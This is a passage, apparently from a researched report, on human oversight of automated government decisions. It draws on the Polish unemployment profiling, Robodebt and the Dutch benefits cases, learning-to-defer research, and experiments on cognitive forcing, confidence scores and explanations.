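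Unemployed people could not see the possible answers or which ones the counsellor had ticked. Anyone who refused profiling was removed from the unemployment register, which listed about 1.07 million people at the end of 2017. People could not appeal separately against a profile. In *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018), Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, accepted the lack of a separate appeal but struck down the system's legal basis because parliament had left a minister to decide which personal data to use.

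In a separate order, *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018), the court noted that the legislation didn't specify whether counsellors could correct the computer's result. Only the staff manual gave them that power. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019, under pressure from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

### Faults that better software would not have fixed

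Better predictions would have prevented only part of this harm. Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, but it was the wrong method for the question the department applied it to. The department also lacked legal authority to use it this way, and ministers had adopted the programme as a budget measure. In the Netherlands, removing nationality from the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but parents whom staff picked at random would still have faced ruinous repayments for small mistakes.

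The Polish formula had a political target built into it. In an internal report, the ministry planned to put 60% of unemployed people in profile II and 20% in each of the other profiles, and it adjusted the formula to approach those proportions. It later changed the target to 70% and 15%. Nobody had tested statistically whether the profiles matched people's needs. Job centres also had too few places on their programmes, which a more accurate formula wouldn't have changed. Managers received bonuses for good employment results, so some offices gave places to people who were likely to find work anyway.

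A counsellor who corrected a wrong profile could help one person, but could do nothing about the target or the shortage of places.

### Discretion moves to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how software gradually took over decisions about Dutch student grants and traffic fines. At first, officials met applicants or read their files and judged each case. Later they worked at screens, where software limited the answers they could enter. Finally the software handled ordinary cases by itself, and discretion passed to its designers, whom claimants never meet. When a designer decides what counts as income, that choice applies to every claimant, as a law would, but without a vote in parliament.

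Poland fits this account only in part. The ministry had a first version of its formula in January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the law that the formula was meant to implement. But the designers were mostly ministry and job-centre staff, and a statistician joined late with a narrow task. Senior officials used the software's design to ration help in a way that parliament never debated. Counsellors also kept some discretion in how they phrased questions and recorded answers. A log of overrides covers neither the formula nor the data entry, so an agency that wants to control discretion has to examine both.

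### Who takes the blame

When a system fails, blame often falls on the last person to touch it, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit. Police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The officers bear some responsibility, because the match was clearly wrong. But the chief had admitted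 that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the officers hadn't chosen to buy it.

A fairer division of responsibility would follow what each party controlled. The vendor should answer for errors it knew about and did not disclose. The agency should answer for choosing the tool, setting its thresholds and deciding how much time staff get. An official should answer for ignoring evidence that they had the time and power to act on.

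In the three benefit schemes, claimants took much of the blame. The royal commission said Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals", words that Albanese quoted as prime minister in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Polish policy-makers justified keeping the scoring secret by saying that unemployed people would cheat. Elish's idea about operators extends easily to claimants who have to explain numbers they didn't produce.

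### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasize the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can satisfy the first kind by adding a person who approves everything. The other two kinds rely on people to tell good machine advice from bad, which experiments often show they cannot do.

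Green's second criticism is that oversight rules can excuse a poor system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a statistical risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. If the court doubted the score's accuracy, it should have examined the score more closely instead of relying on judges to correct it.

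People can sometimes review automated decisions well. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and the Colorado trial has since given more reason for optimism. Even limited review can prevent serious harm. The Australian officers who used to ask employers for payroll records could have corrected the student's debt with one request, but the government had removed that check. Naming an official also gives a claimant someone who must explain the decision.

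This reply doesn't answer Green's second criticism, because a reviewer who catches some errors may also make it easier for an agency to keep a system that causes too many. Green wants agencies to justify both the algorithm and the human oversight before using either in high-stakes decisions, though he doesn't propose removing people.

Green would have the agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and would ban some uses however accurate the software is. Otherwise, how people and the algorithm divide the work depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, while the agency can rely mostly on a trustworthy algorithm if the decision requires little discretion. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the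 agency would have to show by experiment that the algorithm improves their decisions. It would test the arrangement with laypeople, then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it after launch.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

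The Polish ministry ran a pilot in 24 job centres, but used the results to adjust the questionnaire and reach its target proportions. Green's proposal would also have required it to show that counsellors could recognize a wrong profile in the time available. Robodebt is a harder case because the departments that gave cabinet a misleading proposal could have written an equally misleading justification. Publishing that justification might have exposed the use of averaging earlier, but the scheme survived three years of public criticism, so the outside body would have needed the power to refuse or withdraw approval.

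### A test for responsibility

Before an agency counts a person's signature as a safeguard, it can ask who could know about each serious error it fears, who could stop it, and who will have to answer for it. The signature offers real protection only if all three answers include the same person, or people who must act on each other's findings.

The Polish counsellor knew when a client was homeless and could change that client's profile, but she had to justify a change and didn't have to justify leaving the profile alone. The ministry set the target proportions, and she couldn't alter them. The Dutch official had power over a file but didn't know that nationality had helped to select it. The people who built the model did know this, but they never met the parent.

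In Australia, tribunal members knew that averaging was wrong but could cancel only the debt in front of them. The department could have stopped the whole scheme, but nothing forced it to act on the tribunal's findings. A duty to either appeal such rulings or suspend the method would have forced it to respond, perhaps years before the Federal Court case.

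## Which cases should go to a machine and which to a person?

Officials rarely have time to check every automated decision properly, but an agency can choose which cases officials decide. In the simplest arrangement, called deferral, software settles some cases itself and passes the rest to an official. Campagner and colleagues distinguish this from combining two judgements about the same case. Only one party decides each case, so nobody has to work out when to believe the other. Dividing work like this has some support, since Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI handled different sub-tasks.

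### The routing rule

An agency can write its policy as a single rule. It sends a case to a person when

machine's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of review

Expected loss is the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose the machine would get a claim wrong 20% of the time and an official 10% of the time, and a wrong decision does £1,000 of harm. The expected loss is £200 if the machine decides and £100 if the official does, so the official should decide if their review costs less than the £100 reduction in expected loss.

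To estimate the error rates, the agency can draw a random sample of past claims, have the machine and ordinary officials decide them separately, and compare both sets of decisions with the results of a slower, more careful process. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar arrangement for chest X-rays, where three or more radiologists agree on the right answer and a different radiologist supplies the human decision. Counting successful appeals takes less work, but it misses claimants who accept a wrong refusal, and hardly anyone appeals against a wrong payment.

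Harm is harder to estimate. An agency can add up rent arrears, debts and the cost of appeals, but it has to make a policy choice about how much worse it is to refuse someone wrongly than to pay someone wrongly. It should make that choice openly.

Human review takes an official's time and delays everyone else in the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a model of a language model backed by human experts. The best policy in that model defers a question to an expert when the expected harm from the machine's error exceeds the burden of one more review, which depends on the backlog. An office that followed this policy could send a claim to an official in a quiet week and leave an identical claim to the machine in a busy one. This would keep down the combined burden of errors and review, but the second claimant could fairly object.

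### Ten thousand claims

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims. On the 8,000 clear ones, the machine errs 1% of the time and officials 5%, perhaps because they get bored or mistype a figure. On the 2,000 unclear ones, the machine errs 20% of the time and officials 10%.

| Who decides | Errors on clear claims | Errors on unclear claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 80 | 400 | 480 |
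| Officials decide everything | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Officials decide the unclear claims | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| Officials decide half the unclear claims | 80 | 300 | 380 |
| Officials copy the machine on unclear claims | 80 | 400 | 480 |

Sending unclear claims to officials works much better than having either officials or the machine decide every claim, even though neither has improved at the work. On average, officials prevent one error for every ten unclear claims they review, but they would add about four errors for every hundred clear claims.

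If officials always copy the machine, the agency pays for 2,000 reviews and gains nothing from them. If they copy it on a random half of the unclear claims, the total is 380, the same as with half as many reviewers.

The example also assumes that the software can recognise an unclear claim. If 500 unclear claims look clear and stay with the machine, the total rises from 280 to 330. The warehouse claim would probably be one of these, because the employer's return is complete and unambiguous even though it is wrong.

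### Teaching a machine when to hand over

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied classifiers that can decline to answer. In the standard approach, called rejection learning, the machine declines a case when its confidence is too low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* that this ignores how accurate the person who receives the case is. If a machine is bad at detecting an unusual type of melanoma but the doctor is even worse, the machine should still answer.

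They called their alternative learning to defer. It trains the machine to minimise the loss of the whole system:

total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × machine's loss + s × person's loss]

Here s is 1 if the machine leaves the case to the person and 0 if it decides the case itself. Rejection learning replaces the person's loss with a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the person does equally well on every case, but real officials do better on some cases than on others.

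In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) allow for a separate cost of consulting the expert. When consultation is free and all errors count equally, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right. They show that applying this rule by training the machine for accuracy, estimating the expert's accuracy separately, and comparing the two can fail when the machine is a simple model. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, while a machine trained on everyone is fitted as a compromise between the groups and does badly on both. If the machine and the routing rule are trained together, the machine can be fitted to the smaller group.

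A machine trained this way may be poor at the cases it has learned to hand over. An agency that later cuts its reviewers and lets the machine decide every case could then make many more errors than the 480 in the table.

Finding the best combination is also computationally hard. Mozannar and colleagues studied linear rules, which add up weighted facts and compare the total with a cut-off. They proved that even when a perfect pair of such rules exists, one for deciding and one for deferring, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair noticeably better than a coin toss, unless NP and RP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. This result concerns the worst case, and they also showed that commercial optimisation software can find the best pair for moderately large datasets. The software can also cap the share of cases that go to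 people, or require equal error rates across demographic groups. An agency that sorts its claims into a few recognisable types can avoid most of the difficulty by comparing the machine's error rate with the human error rate for each type.

### Shortlists

Software can also narrow an official's choice without making it. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, study systems that give an expert a prediction set, a shortlist of possible answers from which the expert must choose. The objective is to find

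the set S that maximises Pr(the expert's choice from S is right)

The usual method for shortlisting possible answers, conformal prediction, includes every answer that passes a cut-off. It uses past cases to set the cut-off so that the shortlist contains the right answer in, say, 95% of new cases.

De Toni and colleagues use a small example to show that these shortlists are often not the best. Its three possible answers could stand for the ways a job ended: dismissal (40% likely), resignation (35%) and an expired contract (25%). The expert never confuses resignations with expired contracts, but mistakes either for a dismissal 40% of the time. When the true answer is dismissal, the expert guesses. Overall, the expert is right 49% of the time when choosing from all three answers, and 60% of the time when "dismissal" is removed. Conformal prediction can't produce that shorter list, because it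 adds answers in order of likelihood and dismissal comes first.

The more accurate shortlist would be unacceptable for a benefits office, because every claimant who really was dismissed would get the wrong decision and the officer would have no way to enter the right one. Higher average accuracy doesn't prevent this, so an agency would need at least a limit on the error rate for each kind of claimant.

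Letting the officer choose outside the list would restore the power to override, but De Toni and colleagues report that in a large experiment by Straitouri and colleagues, people with that freedom did worse than people without it. De Toni and colleagues also proved that finding the best shortlist, or even getting reliably close to it, is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. They offer a shortcut that builds the list one answer at a time and, by its own estimate of the expert's accuracy, does at least as well as conformal prediction.

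### When the error rates are wrong

A routing rule works well only if it can estimate how accurate the machine will be on each case, and a language model's confidence is an imperfect guide to that. A common way to measure confidence is to have the model answer the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Saketos and colleagues warn that high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so their system has to learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence.

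A system that defers some cases to experts can learn how accurate its model is only from those cases, because nobody checks the others. If the model happens to get the first few reviewed cases right, the system may overestimate its accuracy, stop deferring similar cases, and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. Their analysis assumes that the experts are always right, which would be a poor assumption for most offices.

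Officials' accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients when reading mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper presents a system that gives the machine more cases when the expert is likely to be tired. In tests on ordinary photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy varied over time as that of three real annotators had, the system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time.

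Most of that gain came from knowing the usual pattern over time. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers reduced it by at most 0.36 points. An office might therefore get much of the benefit by giving officials fewer hard claims late in a shift, without keeping a running score for each employee. Mou and colleagues warn that such scores could become a tool for monitoring staff. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but a system that rarely defers can't detect that a tired expert has recovered.

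The cases may also change. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis assumes a fixed mix of cases and unchanged expert behaviour. If employers started using a new form and the machine's error rate on clear claims rose from 1% to 6%, the routed system would make 680 errors, more than the 600 that officials would make alone. The agency wouldn't know, because no official looks at clear claims.

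An agency can guard against machine errors by also sending a random sample of clear claims to people, but a useful audit needs a large sample and reviewers who are more careful than ordinary officials. In a 2% sample of the 8,000 clear claims, or 160 claims, the agency would expect one or two machine errors normally and about three if the error rate doubled, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Ordinary officials would also make about eight errors of their own in that sample, so most disagreements with the machine would be their mistakes.

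### Saving overrides for later

An office that can review only half its unclear claims also has to decide when to use those reviews. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a similar problem, in which a caseworker can override a default rule only a limited number of times. In each period, one place is available for two households. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off, but sometimes the other would benefit more. The caseworker sees how much an override would gain and either uses one or saves it for later.

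The best policy is to override when

gain now ≥ V(periods left, overrides left) − V(periods left, overrides left − 1)

where V is the total welfare the caseworker can expect from the remaining periods. The right-hand side is what one saved override is worth.

If a caseworker has one override and two periods in which to use it, saving it is worth the average gain in the second period. Suppose half of all cases offer no gain and the other half offer a gain of 10. The average is 5, so she should use the override on the first case that offers a gain. Now suppose half offer nothing, 45% offer a gain of 2 and 5% offer a gain of 100. The average is 5.9, so she should pass over a gain of 2 in the first period and save the override in case a rare emergency follows. Multiplying every gain by a thousand changes neither decision. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that, for many common distributions,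 the rate of overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size.

The researchers compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing without an algorithm. The researchers reconstructed a default by training a short decision tree on 34 facts about each household, and they counted every departure from its prediction as an override. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers had 19% lower odds of sending a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

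This fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Nobody had given the caseworkers a budget of overrides, and the data don't show how much any household gained. Some "overrides" may only be cases that a short decision tree predicts badly. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that the vacancy pattern would fit any theory in which discretion responds to scarcity, and that weekend staffing could explain the Monday pattern.

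Limiting overrides suits housing better than benefits. A flat given to one family can't go to another, so it makes sense to save an override for a worse case. But a claimant who qualifies for unemployment benefit is entitled to it however many refusals the officer has already corrected that month. The benefits office is short of reviewing time, but if it capped corrections to save time, it would knowingly leave errors in place.

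### Who gets a person's attention

A count of errors also doesn't show who makes them or who is harmed by them. Madras and colleagues observe that if officials are biased against some group, a less biased machine should send those officials fewer of that group's cases. In tests with simulated decision-makers, a machine that learned when to defer to them improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system, even when they were biased or inconsistent. But members of the group facing bias would then be less likely to have a person consider their case, which they might reasonably regard as a second injustice. It would be better to correct the officials' bias where an agency can.

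When reviewers are scarce, the way an agency ranks cases can widen differences between groups. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare two ways of dividing any scarce public resource. Strict ranking serves the highest category first and works down until the resource runs out, while weighted sharing gives every category a fixed portion. They show that under strict ranking, the ratio between two groups' chances of receiving the resource can grow without limit as the supply shrinks, even if the agency treats everyone within a category alike.

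Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B want a review. The high-priority category contains 80 people from A and 20 from B, and the low-priority category contains the rest. Weighted sharing gives 70% of the reviews to the high-priority category.

| Reviews available | Strict ranking: A / B | Weighted sharing: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90 / 60 | 89 / 56 |
| 100 | 80 / 20 | 62 / 38 |
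| 50 | 40 / 10 | 31 / 19 |

With 150 reviews, strict ranking makes people in A 1.5 times as likely as people in B to get one. With 100, they are four times as likely. With 50, they are still four times as likely, but the gap between the two groups' chances falls from 60 percentage points to 30, so an agency that reported only the gap would seem to be improving. Weighted sharing keeps the ratio near 1.6, but with 100 reviews, 30 high-priority people go without while 30 low-priority people are served.

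Human review can also burden the person whose case is reviewed, since it usually means a longer wait and sometimes closer suspicion. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official impact assessment of Canada's visa triage system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Applicants relied on one another to guess how officials reached decisions. The researchers argue that the assessment doesn't adequately capture the effects of delay. If irregular work histories make claims unclear, assigning cases to people or machines by accuracy will place most of the delay on people with irregular work, and an agency should count that among the drawbacks of review.

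Choosing the right official matters as well, as the Peruvian agency found when its assignment program did worse than managers who knew their staff.

### Automating approvals but not refusals

Some agencies let software grant an application but never reject one. According to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*, Social Security Scotland uses fully automated decisions only when the outcome favours the applicant. For the Scottish Child Payment, the computer checks the criteria and makes the award if the family meets them. Otherwise a case worker assesses the application.

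Canada's immigration department follows a similar policy. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) states that its tools can approve the eligibility part of straightforward applications but cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. The department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

The worked example shows why that training matters. Suppose the machine would refuse 2,000 of the 8,000 clear claims, and 20 of those refusals would be wrong. The agency sends all 2,000 to officials, who err on 5% of them. They wrongly refuse only one of the 20 eligible claimants, but wrongly pay 99 of the 1,980 who aren't eligible. Total errors rise from 280 to 360, and the number of reviews doubles. On these figures, the policy is worth having only if a wrong refusal is more than about five times as harmful as a wrong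 payment, before counting the extra staff time. Many people would accept that ratio for subsistence benefits. But if officials take the missing approval as a hint and refuse everyone, the reviews correct none of the 20 wrong refusals.

Approvals can do harm too. A claimant has no reason to question an automatic award made in error, but may have to repay it when the agency discovers the mistake. Where places are limited, as in the St. Louis housing programme, approving one household means turning away another, so automating only favourable decisions does not protect the households turned away.

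Software can also influence a refusal without recommending it. The Canadian note describes another tool that finds patterns in confirmed cases of misuse. The department uses this tool to select applications for further checks, but doesn't pass its output directly to the officers who decide. This reduces the risk that officers will refuse someone merely because of a flag, but it doesn't prevent the kind of biased selection seen in the Dutch benefits scandal.

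Several American states also limit health insurers' use of AI in decisions about care, but the rules are worded differently in ways that matter. The American Medical Association reports that Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", while Nebraska only prevents an algorithm from being the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A Nebraska insurer might therefore comply by using a human reviewer who adds very little. From January 2027, Georgia insurers will need a licensed provider to review and approve any adverse determination made by AI, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

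Norway's immigration directorate (UDI) automates both grants and rejections. Its *When can a case be decided automatically?* allows this where the regulations set clear conditions, but not where a case requires any discretion, and anyone who appeals can have a person consider the appeal. Rejected applicants get a quick answer, and officials have more time for difficult cases. Error rates can't settle the moral question of whether people are owed a human decision on a refusal, however accurate the machine is. But a clear rule doesn't guarantee that automated refusals will be accurate. The twelve-week rule leaves no room for discretion, yet the machine would still wrongly refuse the warehouse claim because the employer filed a false return.

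## What makes human review an effective check?

An officer could stop the wrong refusal in the warehouse claim if he saw the dismissal letter, had time to read it, understood what it meant, could change the decision and had no reason to fear doing so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) sets out a similar test from earlier research, in which effective overseers have the means to intervene, know enough to recognize a risk, are in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for instance) and are motivated to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that intervening has to be practical, given how often it is necessary, how much effort it takes and the consequences of a delay.

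If any of the officer's conditions is missing, the refusal probably goes out. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, proposes measures that an office could adapt for the first four conditions.

| Condition | The warehouse claim without it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Information the machine lacks | The officer reads the same false return and agrees with it | Audit what reviewers had in front of them |
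| Time | He signs before opening the letter | Compare the usual review time with the time a competent reviewer needs |
| Competence | He reads the letter but doesn't know that it can outweigh the return | Measure how many planted errors he catches without the machine's help |
| Power to change the outcome | He spots the mistake after the refusal has taken effect | Time how long it takes to stop the system in a drill |
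| No penalty for justified disagreement | He lets the refusal stand because overriding it would count against him | Compare the steps and consequences of accepting and rejecting |

The first condition has an exception, since a reviewer with the same file can still catch a document that the software misread. But outside information often matters. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of algorithm-assisted student advising at Georgia State University, where about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm didn't have. The paper also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored a machine and could intervene were less likely to do so when its recommendations were least accurate.

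Even a little extra work can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with a system. Polish counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one, and Beck and colleagues found that workers flagged fewer figures when they also had to correct them. However, Lee and colleagues report that workers on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. An agency could remove the imbalance in effort by asking reviewers for a short reason whether they accept or reject the system's output.

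### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs, called cognitive forcing functions, meant to make people think before they accept a machine's answer. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's advice, some had to click to see the advice, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

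When the AI was wrong, participants with a forcing design followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the advice immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the other group. But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that people with a forcing design did roughly five points worse when the AI was right. Forcing helped people reject bad advice, but it apparently also led them to reject some good advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay.

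Newer results conflict on whether people do better when they try a problem before consulting AI. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), 130 people solved brain teasers. Those who tried a problem before using ChatGPT did better than those who had it from the start, and also asked it more questions. In a randomized trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians diagnosing cases scored 85% with AI as a first opinion, 82% with AI as a second opinion and 75% with ordinary resources only. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

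One possible reason is that the AI alone scored 87%, well above the unaided clinicians, and people who commit to an answer may be slow to give it up. If so, deciding first will help most where officials are about as good as the machine or better. Deciding first also doesn't remove the machine's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts made their own estimates from pathology images and on average moved about halfway towards the AI's figure after seeing it. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure.

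If reviewers record their own decision before seeing the software's recommendation, an agency can tell whether they relied on the recommendation or already agreed with it, a distinction that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) stresses. Doing this in every case would use up much of the time that the software saves, but the agency could ask for it in a random tenth of cases.

### Advice on request and prompts to reflect

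In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, compared ways of offering AI advice. It gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States everyday scenarios designed to trigger known biases. One group had no AI, a second could click for a chatbot's advice, a third saw the advice by default, and a fourth had a chatbot that asked questions to make them reflect. The table gives the size of three biases in percentage points, partly calculated from BIT's regressions.

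| Bias | No AI | On request | By default | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a worse meeting room because more money was already spent | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Leaving the better taxi route after one bad trip | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Giving up a cheap subscription when a decoy offer appeared | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Advice given by default substantially reduced the first two biases. It also almost removed the effect of an irrelevant number on people's estimates of daily births in the United States. But it tripled the decoy effect. The chatbot correctly identified the decoy, an offer included only to make a more expensive one look attractive, and then called the more expensive one the most logical choice. A person reviewing this advice would have found that its recommendation contradicted its correct diagnosis.

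The reflective chatbot had no clear effect on any of these biases, though it made people's answers to two related moral dilemmas more consistent. When BIT took the AI away and gave everyone similar problems, the groups did equally well, so nobody seemed to have learned a lasting habit.

These results are less reliable than one would expect from the sample size. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those shown advice and 65% of those prompted to reflect. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the uneven dropout could reverse some of the results. The scenarios also tested whether mostly sound advice improves a person's own choice, whereas a reviewer's main task is to notice when advice is wrong.

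*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that task. Its 214 participants reviewed a language model's plan and draft for five writing jobs, three of which contained planted errors. Before the review, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

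People prompted to look for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those prompted to answer what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people with no prompt. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the result reversed, and the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt. The paper recommends the assumptions prompt as the most effective at reducing over-reliance, but the results are too unstable to support that conclusion. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so asking staff which prompt they like is a poor way to choose one.

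A reflective prompt also can't supply a missing fact. It may remind an officer to look for a dismissal letter, but if the letter isn't in the file, he will only think harder about the employer's return. And prompts may become less effective with repeated use. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and notes "alert fatigue" among physicians. An office might do better to reserve prompts for cases with conflicting evidence.

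Software can also comment on an officer's reasoning instead of recommending a decision. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared the two approaches for investment choices, and 10 participants preferred comments while 11 preferred recommendations. The comments revealed gaps in people's reasoning, and the recommendations gave them options they hadn't considered.

### Showing how sure the machine is

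A confidence score helps a reviewer only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a machine is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence, the score matches its overall accuracy, but reviewers cannot use it to pick out mistakes.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked 110 participants to guess which colour of dot was most common in an animation. Participants then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their guesses. The study varied how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. It measured this with AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

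| AI accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The last AI was wrong far more often than the first, yet it helped people much more. If people always knew when the AI was wrong, they could follow it when it was right and use their own judgement otherwise:

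best joint accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

Here a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong. If people do as well on those questions as on the rest, the formula gives 84% for the fourth AI and 81% for the fifth. Participants came fairly close to both. With an uninformative score, the best they could do was follow either their own judgment or the AI, whichever was more accurate, and that was the AI at 66%.

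An agency choosing between two systems should therefore test their confidence scores as well as their accuracy. The benefit may be smaller in an office, because few officials get the feedback that participants had. Participants learned the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could find out what the scores meant. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a message showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference.

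A single score also may not show how much it depends on the choice of model. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university that gave admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. They built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applications, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The officers didn't know that the models disagreed, so the experiment tested how they reacted to arbitrary differences in scores, not whether a warning about uncertainty would help.

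When admissions officers saw the higher of an applicant's two conflicting scores, the applicant was 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. Their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of that size would still mean about a quarter more admissions. The officers may have sensibly discounted small differences in the score, or they may have paid little attention to the score at all. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first would be evidence of good review.

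### Why explanations sometimes mislead

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. Each of 308 participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a language model that was right on half of them. The model's answers came alone, with a written explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The last two columns show how accurate people would be, by calculation, with models of different quality if they responded to right answers and to wrong answers as they did in the study.

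| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Much of the disagreement between studies arises because this effect seems helpful when the AI is usually right but dangerous when researchers focus on its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was usually right, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 75% without measurably reducing correct overrides, though people were hardly better at telling correct advice from wrong.

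Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it look more authoritative. "The claimant resigned, according to official records" sounds authoritative, but a link that opens the dismissal letter beside the employer's return lets the officer check the claim in seconds.

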